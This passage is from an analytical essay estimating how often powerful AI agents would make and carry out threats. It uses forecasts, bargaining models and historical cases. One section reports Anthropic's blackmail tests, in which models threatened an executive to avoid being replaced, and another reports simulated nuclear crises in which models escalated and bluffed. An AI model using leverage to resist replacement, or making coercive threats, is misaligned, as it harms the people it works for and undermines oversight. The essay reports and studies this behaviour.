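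Several developers are fairly close to the frontier, but this is weak evidence of how many will hold decisive power later. One reason is that followers keep up partly by studying a leader's published results or training on its models' outputs, and a leader that wanted to dominate could withhold both.

Automated research could also turn a lag of a few months into a much larger gap in capabilities. If progress became ten times as fast, a follower that stayed four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at today's pace. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also treats the gap in capabilities as what matters, and argues that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's. Progress may hit limits while the leader is still far from controlling the physical economy, and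 followers could then catch up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* therefore goes too far in claiming that, as the leading system races to improve itself, the leader's advantage "can only grow as time goes on".

Similar models don't imply similar economies either. *Decisive Economic Advantage* makes this point about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost in January 2025. But it concedes that imitation has always eroded commanding technological leads, including Britain's in machinery.

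### Published probabilities

The most direct forecast comes from the prediction site Metaculus, in its question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023). A singleton is a world with a single power at the top. In November 2025, 59 forecasters put the chance of a singleton at 33 percent, which implies a 67 percent chance of a multipolar world.

In April 2025, 18 traders on Manifold, another prediction site, gave a 64 percent chance to *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. The market requires only that the first superintelligence become more powerful than any single government before a second one exists. A system could meet that condition while being weaker than several governments acting together, so the remaining 36 percent isn't the chance of a multipolar outcome.

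*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an undated essay, gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for sole control and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe, for a combined probability of about 17 percent. It gives a one-third chance of a multipolar attempt and a three-quarters chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe, for a combined 25 percent. The remaining 58 percent is catastrophe, mostly AI takeover.

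A self-published paper, *Fragmented Superintelligence (FSI)* (2026), estimates 55 to 65 percent for several superintelligent systems in sustained competition.

| Forecast | Date | One power | Several powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 33% | 67% (implied) |
| *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* | April 2025 | 64% (weaker test) | No figure |
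| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Undated | 17% | 25% |
| *Fragmented Superintelligence (FSI)* | March 2026 | No figure | 55–65% |

The 25 percent can't be used directly in the chain because it includes futures in which the nuclear powers build one superintelligence together, which would have no rival to threaten. It also leaves out futures in which several AI systems take over and divide the world among themselves, which count as catastrophes in the essay. Depending on how likely these two kinds of future are, the chance of a multipolar outcome could be anywhere from almost zero to 83 percent under the same forecast.

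Some writers think a single dominant power is more likely but don't give a probability. Forethought expects one country or a coalition of allies to become far more powerful than all others, because fast-growing capabilities could turn a small lead into a decisive one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* says that most plausible scenarios with early AGI also tend towards a single power.

Because the definitions differ so much, 20 to 80 percent is a reasonable working range for the chance that several powerful agents coexist, given a future that contains such advanced agents at all. The invented example of the whole chain used 40 percent, so using either end of this range would only halve or double its total, while the later factors could change it by far more.

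### Mergers and early deals

Rivals who don't know which of them will win have a reason to share power. finm (2026) argues in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that the United States and China should both prefer a guaranteed share of future power to a gamble on all of it. The benefit of such a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer.

Suppose each side values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning everything, each would accept any share above 25 percent, which leaves half of all resources to bargain over. If one side has a 90 percent chance, it needs at least 81 percent and the other needs 1 percent, so 18 percent is left. At 99 percent, only about 2 percent is left.

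A deal of this kind could make a multipolar outcome more likely, because both sides would survive when one might otherwise have taken everything. They may then carry their rivalry into space. OscarD, a commenter on the post by finm, worries about this outcome and lists war and threats among its dangers. He would prefer a joint superintelligence in which each country has some influence over a single set of decisions. That would be a merger, and it would also solve the problem of enforcing a treaty between two powers.

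Enforcement is a serious obstacle to ordinary deals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AGIs won't bargain at all, because a leader would still gain by attacking after taking concessions. Forethought describes a possible solution in which both countries build every military and law-enforcement AI to obey the treaty and check each other's systems. This would require reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, which may never be possible with enough confidence. If it were possible, and the treaty removed each side's ability to cause serious harm, the outcome would no longer be multipolar in the sense relevant to threats, even with two governments.

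But negotiating a merger gives both sides an opportunity to make threats. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and rosehadshar, 2026) says that other countries might threaten the leading country with war, or with cutting off parts for chipmaking, to get access to its AI. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a state joins an international project only "under major threats".

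Bargaining theory explains why such threats can benefit the side that makes them. In a common model from the mathematician John Nash, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the gain from making one. Suppose that a merger is worth 100 and that each side would have 20 without it, so each gets 50. If one side can commit to attacking when talks fail, and the attack would leave it with 15 and the other side with nothing, the gain from a deal rises to 85. The aggressor then gets 57.5 and the other side gets 42.5. Both sides therefore have a reason to build up their ability to harm each other before the talks begin, and if the talks then fail, one of them may have to carry out a threat.

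The chain omits these threats if they happen during a short struggle for power, so a merger could lower the chain's total while adding to the suffering it leaves out. The period of risk would at least be brief, and would mostly come before anyone had the resources of other star systems. That timing is a strong reason to prefer an early merger to a lasting rivalry.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think many powerful AGIs would be safer than one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AGI wins, there is a 10 percent chance that it is friendly, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems will be on humanity's side. They accept that persistent conflict, including the risk of extreme suffering, could reverse this conclusion. The friendly minority would also be an obvious target for threats, because its members care what happens to people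 and the others may not.

### Threats under a single dominant power

Threats could be carried out even without a multipolar outcome, because a power that controls everything humans have settled could still meet an alien civilisation. Forethought puts the chance at around 50 percent that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out. This estimate makes distant rivals hard to dismiss, although it isn't the chance of a hostile meeting. Will Aldred, another commenter on the post by finm, counts the possibility of meeting aliens in favour of a merger, since a united civilisation might bargain from a stronger position.

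A dominant power may also split. Forethought gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing obvious then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. A government could prevent this, and a shared ideology or binding commitments enforced by AI might too. Copies of one AI system with the same verified goals would probably be less likely to split than a coalition of states. A faction matters for the estimate only if it gains the capacity to harm what the others value. If it keeps that capacity, the outcome has become multipolar.

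The cases that remain need a term of their own. If M is the expected suffering from executed threats in a multipolar future, U is the same for a future with one dominant power, and p is the chance of a multipolar outcome, the total is

p × M + (1 − p) × U

If U is a tenth of M and p is 40 percent, leaving out the second part makes the total 13 percent too low. If p is 10 percent, the total is 47 percent too low, so someone confident that one power will win can't ignore the threats that power might still face.

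## The chance that threats are made

In a future with several powerful agents, the expected number of serious threats depends on how often one agent could threaten another, how often it would gain by doing so, and how often an agent that stood to gain would make the threat. Nobody has estimated how many opportunities for threats there would be. More can be said about when a threat benefits the agent making it, and experiments with language models give some evidence of what current AI systems do when a threat might help them.

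### When a threat pays

Take a threatener that always goes ahead after a refusal. Let q be the chance that the target yields, G the threatener's gain if it does, and C the cost of carrying out the threat. K is the expected loss from retaliation and a damaged reputation, which the threatener suffers whether or not the target yields. The threat is worth making if

q × G > (1 − q) × C + K

which rearranges to

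q > (C + K) / (G + C)

For example, an AI system considers demanding 30 units of resources from a rival under threat. Carrying out the threat if the rival refuses would use up 10 units, and the system expects to lose another 6 whether or not the rival yields, because other agents will trust it less. The threat is profitable on average only if the chance of yielding is above 16/40, or 40 percent. At 50 percent, the average profit is 15 − 5 − 6 = 4 units, and at 30 percent the average loss is 4. If the system lost 30 units from reduced trust instead of 6, the threat could never be profitable, because even a rival certain to yield would hand over no more than the system lost.

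If a threatener bluffs by carrying out its threat after only half of all refusals, it loses an average of 5 per refusal instead of 10. The threat is then worth making if the target has at least a 31 percent chance of yielding. But targets who notice the bluffing will refuse more often.

The condition also explains why an agent with 2 percent of the world's resources might threaten one with 98 percent. A demand for 1 percent of all resources would take about a hundredth of what the larger agent owns and increase the smaller agent's holdings by half. If the smaller agent would lose only 0.1 percent of all resources by carrying out the threat, a 9 percent chance that the larger agent yields would be enough. If the larger agent would destroy it in return, the smaller agent would be risking its whole 2 percent and would need a 67 percent chance. A weak agent is therefore much more dangerous when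 it can make threats from somewhere safe, such as a star system that nobody can conquer.

### Baumann's three conditions

Baumann's conditions for extortion have an exact form in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. The essay compares three situations: the target gives in (a), nothing happens (b), or the threatener carries out the threat (c). With 1 for the threatener's utility and 2 for the target's, the ratios are

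- r₁ = (a₁ − b₁) / (b₁ − c₁), what the threatener can gain divided by what it can lose
- r₂ = (b₂ − a₂) / (a₂ − c₂), what the target can save by refusing divided by what it can lose by refusing
- t = (b₂ − c₂) / (b₁ − c₁), the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener.

As a rule of thumb, extortion works well only if r₁ > 1, r₂ < 1 and t > 1.

The table applies the ratios to two examples. In the first, Alice has a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost to her of $500. In the second, which uses invented figures, a nuclear power demands $10 billion from another, and a war would cost each side $1 trillion.

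| Threat | r₁ | r₂ | t | Chance of yielding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands $1,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 33% |
| Alice demands $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 98% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 5% |
| "Give us $10 billion or we bomb you" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 99% |

Alice's demand for $1,000 meets every condition. If she asks for only $10, Bob will probably pay, but the money isn't worth the risk to her. If she asks for $9,000, Bob has little reason to give in, since the threatened outcome is hardly worse for him than paying. Only demands between $500 and $5,000 satisfy both r₁ > 1 and r₂ < 1.

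The nuclear demand fails because the threatener would risk a trillion dollars to gain ten billion. The essay uses the Cold War as its example and treats t as large there, which would favour the threat. That seems mistaken, because a counterattack raises the threatener's cost, the denominator of both r₁ and t. Nuclear powers made threats in the Cold War, but mostly to deter attacks. A state gains far more than $10 billion by preventing an invasion, so r₁ is higher for a deterrent threat than for a demand for tribute.

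With no reputational cost, a threat is worth making if the target's chance of yielding is above 1 / (1 + r₁). A ratio of 1 is therefore not a special cutoff. If r₁ > 1, less than an even chance is enough, and a threat with r₁ = 0.5 is still worth making if the target is 70 percent likely to yield.

The condition on t is the weakest of the three. When the demand is a sum of money worth the same to both sides, the condition is redundant, because r₁ > 1 and r₂ < 1 already imply that t is above 2. When the two agents value different things, t depends on how one compares their utilities. Doubling every number in the target's utility function doubles t but does not change the target's behavior. If an AI system that wants computer chips threatens one that cares about animals, t > 1 has no clear meaning until someone chooses a common scale for their utilities.

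### What advanced agents change

People find it hard to commit themselves to a threat that would leave them worse off if they carried it out. An AI system might write the commitment into its own program or hand the decision to an automatic system that it can't switch off. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. More credible threats mean a higher q, so more threats would be worth making. The ability to make binding commitments also makes honest deals easier. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, and agents who trade more have more to lose by making enemies.

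If agents can inspect each other's code, a threatener can find out in advance which targets would yield. In the example with the demand for 30 units, the threatener needs a 40 percent chance of yielding. Imagine that it can choose among 100 possible targets:

| Targets who would yield | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | No threats | 30 threats, none carried out |
| 60 of 100 | 100 threats, 40 carried out | 60 threats, none carried out |

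Perfect inspection reduces the number of threats carried out to zero in both rows, but in the first row it leads to 30 more threats being made. An estimate based only on the number of threats made would get the effect of inspection wrong in that row.

An agent that can modify its own goals could make itself want to punish anyone who refuses. This would make its threats more credible, provided that the target can verify the change. But the agent decides whether to change by its present goals, and by those goals carrying out the threat is as undesirable as before. Targets can modify themselves too, for instance by caring less about whatever a threatener could harm, or by adopting a surrogate goal. Caring less about suffering would be a serious drawback for an altruistic agent, because it would then also do less to prevent suffering unrelated to threats.

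### The target's policy

A target's policy affects how many threats it will face if others know the policy. Threateners have no reason to commit themselves if they know the target will never yield, but if they know it will always yield, they have reason to make every threat for which G is larger than K.

A target could also yield only sometimes. If the threatener loses 10 units by carrying out the threat and 6 in lost trust, a demand for 30 units isn't worth making when the target is known to yield 35 percent of the time. To deter a demand for 90 units, the target would have to yield less than 16 percent of the time. A policy of refusing large demands more often than small ones could therefore make every demand unprofitable without ruling out concessions.

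The expected number of threats is very sensitive to what the estimator assumes about targets. If a threatener can't tell targets apart and has 20 opportunities to demand 30 units, it makes no threats when 35 percent of targets would yield, but 20 when 45 percent would. Real threateners differ in their costs, so the total number of threats across many of them would change more gradually, but an estimator who is unsure about targets' policies should still use a wide range for it.

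### Why threats might be rare

Extortion is already a crime in human societies, and agents could form coalitions to punish it in future. According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, criminalizing extortion works reasonably well, given how risk-averse most people are. An AI system might not be risk-averse. If it cares only about its average return, a fine of 40 units with a 50 percent chance of conviction adds 20 to its expected costs. In the example, the threat would still be worth making if the target were more than 90 percent likely to yield. A legal system that deters most people might therefore need to be harsher, or better at catching offenders, to deter AI systems.

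Agents who deal with each other repeatedly have another reason not to make threats. If trade with the target brings the threatener 4 units a year and would end after a threat, the threatener would lose 32 units over eight years, more than a one-off gain of 30. How much this deters threats probably depends on the system. Payne describes a 2025 study he took part in, where language models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In these games, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Google's Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when that turned out badly for them.

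The gains from trade between advanced agents could be enormous. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia while a small group of utilitarians gets all the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they wanted. Agents could also trade because they differ over which resources they want, how soon they want them, or how much risk they will accept. But Forethought expects much smaller gains between agents that each want as much of everything as they can get. For example, two groups who want to fill space with worship of different gods have little to offer each other. Agents like these also have the most to gain from extra resources, so they are the most tempted to make threats, and trade does the least to discourage them.

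Some kinds of wealth are useless to an extortionist. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives the example of Bob, who has a PhD but no money. Alice could threaten to erase the PhD, along with his memory of it, but he would have nothing to give her. This protection would be weak in a future where most wealth consists of energy and matter, which anyone can use.

Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find it obvious that a legal system which reliably prevented such threats would be stable, or that all sides would agree to it. There are good reasons to share their doubt. An agent that expects to profit from threats would want compensation for giving them up, and might demand as much as it could have extorted. The parties would also have to agree on which proposals count as threats, which is difficult even in simple cases. And strong defences around a star system would keep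 out a police force as well as a rival.

The argument that threats will be rare is strongest for agents that share a legal system, trade a lot and can punish each other. Most pairs of agents might fit that description, at least at first. But a few exceptions could account for nearly all serious threats, so a typical pair isn't a good guide to the expected number.

### Blackmail tests

The best-known evidence of AI systems making threats comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI agent that can read a fictional company's emails and send its own. The emails show that an executive called Kyle will have Alex replaced that day and that he is having an affair. They also imply that colleagues have failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board are out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors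 agree with him. In the main version, Alex also has the goal of serving American interests, which the fictional company no longer shares. Another version leaves out this conflict.

Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. These are the percentages of runs in which some of the models attempted blackmail:

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
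| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |

No model attempted blackmail in a control version with neither a planned replacement nor a conflict of goals. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

Anthropic designed the scenario to produce blackmail. Its staff kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and deliberately closed off the alternatives. The rates therefore estimate how often a model makes a threat when that seems to be its only option. Estimating how many threats to expect also requires knowing how often AI systems get into such situations, which the experiment doesn't measure. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

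The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, the model concluded that it was a test in 65 percent of runs and that it was real in 21 percent. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs it called real and in 6.5 percent of those it called a test. So the artificial setting may have made threats less common than in reality, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

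The blackmail rates don't show how often a model would have carried out its threat if Kyle had refused. In some runs, models exposed the affair without making a demand. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to Kyle's wife while pretending to be an automated security system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once wrote to all the company's employees. These exposures don't count as executed threats because the models used them to stop the replacement directly.

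Newer results are very different. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which presents a way of prompting models to reason through ethical questions, repeated the blackmail scenario. It reports refusals, or answers that reached the length limit while the model was still deliberating. The paper rightly calls for harder and less public scenarios. The original was so widely discussed that newer models may have learned to recognise it. If so, a refusal is weak evidence of how they would treat an unfamiliar opportunity for blackmail.

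### Simulated crises

Simulated international crises more closely resemble threats between powerful agents. Payne ran 21 games across seven scenarios, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could be anything from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

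The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. If that were the chance of yielding, a threat would be worth making only when the gain from success was at least 2.7 times the loss from carrying it out, even with no loss of reputation. But 27 percent may be too high, since an opponent might have de-escalated anyway. De-escalating in this game also meant only being less aggressive, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

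Many of the threats were bluffs. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 and repeatedly failed to act on them, and its opponents learned to ignore it. Threats to destroy the enemy's homeland were far more common than attempts to do so. Play reached at least the level of a strategic nuclear threat in 76 percent of games, but full nuclear war broke out only three times. Two of those wars began when the simulation's random accidents escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Gemini started the third deliberately, to strike before an attack it believed was coming, so none of the three was an executed threat.

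The rules of the game strongly encourage escalation. Each turn, the side that escalates more gains territory, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the models have nothing to trade, and in some scenarios the models are told that defeat means the end of their country. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline, winning 75 percent of them and none of its games without one. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for reliable statistics. His results show that these models can reason about credibility and use threats as a strategy, but they provide little evidence of how often AI systems would threaten each other where cooperation is beneficial.

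*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test that does not reward escalation, asked eight models to recommend what a real country should do in 76 escalation scenarios. The five options ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 percent of the recommendations were nuclear threats, while fewer than 2 percent were nuclear use.

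When Jensen and colleagues put the same question to a model five times, however, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Averaged across models, 31 percent of recommendations for North Korea were to make nuclear threats or use nuclear weapons, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual military doctrines.

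Answering a multiple-choice question is also very different from taking part in a crisis. A recommended threat has no consequences, and the model gets no feedback on whether the other side gave in. The options also leave out conditional deals, which some models seem likely to choose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions about arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

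These studies found threats in 0 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model, the setting and the alternatives. An experiment would come closer to measuring this factor if it let models trade over many rounds, made them lose something by carrying out a threat, and recorded what they did after a refusal.

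## Threats carried out because someone misjudged

Since carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have, anyone estimating the execution rate has to explain why capable agents would miss an outcome that both prefer. One explanation is that they misjudge each other. (Another, which the next section covers, is that they bind themselves to demands that can't all be met.)

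### The puzzle of costly conflict

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states that take the costs of war into account would ever fight. Suppose two states are bargaining over $100. A war would cost each $20 and give each a 50 percent chance of winning the full $100, so it is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average. Both would do better than this with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $60 and $40.

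Suppose the first of two states would win a war with probability p, and the war would do damage worth c₁ of the prize to the first state and c₂ to the second. Both then prefer peace whenever the first state's share of the prize is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This range is as wide as the damage to both states combined, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The argument assumes that the states can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble.

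If the two sides disagree about their strength, there may be no such range. When each state is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. In 1904, Russia's leaders believed they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. But announcing this wouldn't have helped, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

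Such disagreements can come from private information or from poor reasoning. Two perfectly rational agents with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, but people often don't. Fearon suggests that poor reasoning may matter more in disagreements about military strength. He knows of no clear case in which leaders concluded from an opponent's firmness that their own side was more likely to lose. More capable agents should make fewer mistakes of that kind, but they would still have private information.

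### A threatener that has to guess

Two agents can agree about who is stronger and still end up in conflict because one doesn't know how much the other minds being harmed. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares coercers to poker players, who can see their own cards but not anyone else's. Such a threatener gains more from a larger demand if the target yields, but more targets will refuse it.

A simple model shows how this leads to executed threats. The target would lose an amount L if the threatener carried out the threat, and only the target knows L. The threatener knows only that L is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It demands d, is certain to go ahead after a refusal, and pays a cost c when it does. The target yields if L is at least as large as d, so the chance of a refusal is d and the chance of yielding is 1 − d. The threatener's average profit is

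d(1 − d) − cd

A slightly larger demand changes this profit at the rate 1 − 2d − c. The profit is highest when that rate is zero, which gives

d = (1 − c) / 2

The chance of a refusal equals the demand, d, so d is also the execution rate. If carrying out the threat costs nothing, the threatener demands 0.5 and executes half of its threats. If it costs 0.5, the threatener demands 0.25 and executes a quarter. Fearon derives a more general formula for states that demand territory. It gives the same result if the other state's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, unless the state making the demand is so strong that it would demand everything.

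Both agents in this model behave rationally. Suppose that c is zero and the target would lose 0.2. The threatener demands 0.5, the target refuses, and the threatener inflicts the loss of 0.2. Both would have preferred a payment of 0.1. But the threatener can't tell which targets would lose this little, and if it demanded only 0.1 from everyone, its average profit would fall from 0.25 to 0.09.

The result depends on how uncertain the threatener is. Let L now be equally likely to be anywhere between a and 1. A demand of a is safe, because every target would rather pay it than suffer the harm. The chance that a target refuses a larger demand is (d − a) / (1 − a). The best demand is still (1 − c) / 2, unless that is below a, in which case the threatener demands a and nobody refuses. These are the execution rates:

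| Smallest possible loss (a) | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Uncertainty leads to executed threats only if it is wide enough. When a is 0.5, the threatener knows the target's loss to within a factor of two, and it earns more by making the safe demand than by risking a larger one. With c at zero, the rate of executed threats falls from 29 percent to 2 percent as a rises from 0.3 to 0.49.

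The factor of two applies only when all losses in the range are equally likely. Suppose instead that 90 percent of targets would lose 1 if the threat were carried out, and the other 10 percent would lose 0.5. Demanding 1 brings in 0.9 on average, while demanding 0.5, which every target would accept, brings in only 0.5. The threatener therefore demands 1 and carries out 10 percent of its threats. So a few targets with unusually little to lose can keep the execution rate well above zero, even when the threatener knows a lot about its targets.

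Targets may also refuse a demand because yielding could invite more demands. In 1939, the Soviet Union threatened Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. The three Baltic states let Soviet troops in, but Finland refused to give up some tiny islands, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to demand more later. This led to a war that, in Fearon's account, both sides clearly wanted to avoid. In the model, suppose that yielding makes the target lose an extra 0.2 because other extortionists will notice. If c is zero, the threatener lowers its demand to 0.4, but targets now refuse whenever they would lose less than 0.6 from the threat being carried out, so the execution rate rises from 50 to 60 percent.

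The threatener's own reputation has a similar effect. A threatener's average profit from its best demand is (1 − c)² / 4. Suppose 100 threateners have values of c spread evenly between 0 and 1. If making a threat doesn't itself reduce their profit, all 100 make threats and 25 carry them out. If each threat reduces profit by 0.1 through lost trust, only the 37 with c below about 0.37 still gain by making one, and 15 of them carry it out. The execution rate rises from 25 to 41 percent because the remaining threateners have the lowest c and so make the largest demands. An estimator who lowers the number of threats to allow for reputation should therefore raise the execution rate too.

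In the model, the threatener can make only one demand. If it could lower its demand after a refusal, it would reach a deal with some of the targets who would otherwise refuse. But targets with a lot to lose would then also refuse at first, hoping for a lower demand. A threatener may commit to a single demand for this reason.

### Why talking doesn't settle it

A target that would lose only 0.2 would like to tell the threatener so, but a target that would lose 0.9 also has reason to claim that it would lose only 0.2. Fearon proves that if making a statement doesn't itself reduce the target's payoff, and the threatener doesn't choose its demand at random, the threatener will make the same demand whatever the target says. The risk of war is then the same as if the target had said nothing.

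Targets can misjudge threateners for the same reason. Suppose a threatener demands 5 units from a target that would lose 10 if the threat were carried out. Yielding is worthwhile only if the chance of execution is above 50 percent. If 30 percent of threateners are committed, the rest are bluffing, and the target can't tell them apart, it should refuse. The committed threateners then carry out their threats, so 30 percent of all threats are executed, although each committed threatener would have got its 5 units if it could have proved that it was serious.

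Something like this happened in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia couldn't tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight, since Russia had reason to say it whether or not it would fight. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria, because he didn't want his country to look like the aggressor. Britain's foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

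Actions can be more convincing than words, but only if a bluffer would be unwilling to take them. Mobilising troops can work because it creates a real risk of war, which a state that doesn't want to fight has more reason to avoid. Fearon points out that such signals don't remove the danger of miscalculation and may even increase it. A threatener that destroys something to show it is serious has already carried out part of its threat.

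### What advanced agents could prove to each other

Advanced AI systems would plausibly have less trouble with private information than people do, because an AI system might be able to give a rival a copy of itself to examine. If agents can prove what they know, they may all end up doing so because silence makes others suspicious, a process economists call unravelling.

For example, suppose five targets would lose 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 units if a threatener carried out its threat, and the threatener would lose nothing by doing so. If the threatener can't tell the targets apart, its best demand is 60. Three targets pay, and it carries out the threat against the other two. Suppose instead that each target can prove its loss, and the threatener demands 10 percent less than any loss a target proves. The three targets with the smallest losses all gain by offering proof. The threatener then knows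 that any target that doesn't offer proof would lose 80 or 100, so it demands 80 from those targets. The target that would lose 80 now gains by offering proof too, and the threatener can infer that the last target would lose 100.

| | No proof possible | Proof possible |
|---|---|---|
| Threats carried out | 2 | 0 |
| Paid to the threatener | 180 | 280 |
| Total loss to the targets | 240 | 280 |

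Unravelling prevents both threats from being carried out, but it leaves the targets worse off as a group. It also makes threats much more profitable, so agents may make more of them. Agents may also make more threats when they can inspect each other's code.

Unravelling can also fail. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country with a strong army could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. A rival would launch a surprise attack if it knew the weak point, but not if it had only a 50 percent chance of picking the right place. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the rival thinks the country is probably weak, it offers too little, and they go to war.

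DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that agents disclose information on conditions. The strong country could commit to admitting inspectors only if its rival has committed to leaving the weak point alone and accepting an agreed split. They prove that if agents can make such commitments, every outcome that avoids waste can be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone, as long as each agent gets at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it. The proof assumes that

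- nobody can disclose something false
- each agent can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the commitments of the others
- all agents start from the same probabilities about each other's private information
- they can coordinate through a random signal that they all trust.

This is a strong result about what is possible, but it doesn't predict that agents will avoid carrying out threats. Many wasteful outcomes are equilibria under the same assumptions. In some of the efficient outcomes, a threatener takes a great deal and the target always gives in. The equilibria also depend on agents responding as harshly as they can to any agent that doesn't use the right commitment. If every agent uses the right one, nobody is punished, but an agent with incompatible software might be punished by mistake.

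### Obstacles to proof

The biggest obstacle is verification, because a system that hands over a copy of its code has to prove that this code controls what it does. The copy could be fake, or the system could have other copies elsewhere with different instructions. A copy that detects it is under inspection could behave well until the inspection ends. Smarter systems might invent both better proofs and better deceptions, and nobody knows which would improve faster. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its internal numbers, so systems from different developers may not be able to read each other's commitments unless the developers plan for it.

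Disclosure may also make an agent more vulnerable, because a rival that reads its source code may learn its secrets without revealing any of its own. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting a copy of each agent into a secure box, where the copies could examine each other and report only what both sides had agreed to share. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Both agents would still need a way to verify that they can trust the box.

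Agents may also be short of time, especially early on. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, a leading system could defeat its rivals within days, and few agents would then spend months building inspection systems. The five-factor chain excludes threats made and carried out in a brief struggle for power, so the shortage of time affects the estimate only if its effects last. For instance, an agent might come out of the struggle with a commitment it can't undo or with no way to prove what it has done.

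Computation is a further limit. If an agent predicts a rival by simulating it, and the rival does the same, the simulations may never end. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making every program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability at each level of simulation. Lowering this probability reduces what anyone can gain by cheating, but the simulations are only sure to stop once unconditional cooperation comes up at two levels in a row. At a probability of 10 percent, an agent could gain up to 23 percent of the largest possible payoff by cheating, and the simulations would need about 110 levels on average. At 1 percent, the possible gain falls to 2 percent, but the average rises to about 10,100 levels. The number of program calls also grows exponentially with the number of levels. Other methods may need less computation, but this one would be hard to use with systems that take a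 lot of computation to run even once.

These obstacles don't rule out a low execution rate, because inspections don't have to be perfect. In the uniform model, the threatener stops risking refusal once it knows the target's loss to within a factor of two. Agents that have traded with each other for centuries might know that much without looking at any code.

Misjudgment is more likely when one side is human. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* notes that people and AI have no record of earlier wars with each other to help them judge their chances. The two sides may also draw different conclusions from the same data, and people who think AI systems can only ever be obedient tools might not bargain with them at all. Some of this would apply between AI systems too, since they would also have no earlier wars to learn from and might fight with untested weapons.

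### How often states carry out threats

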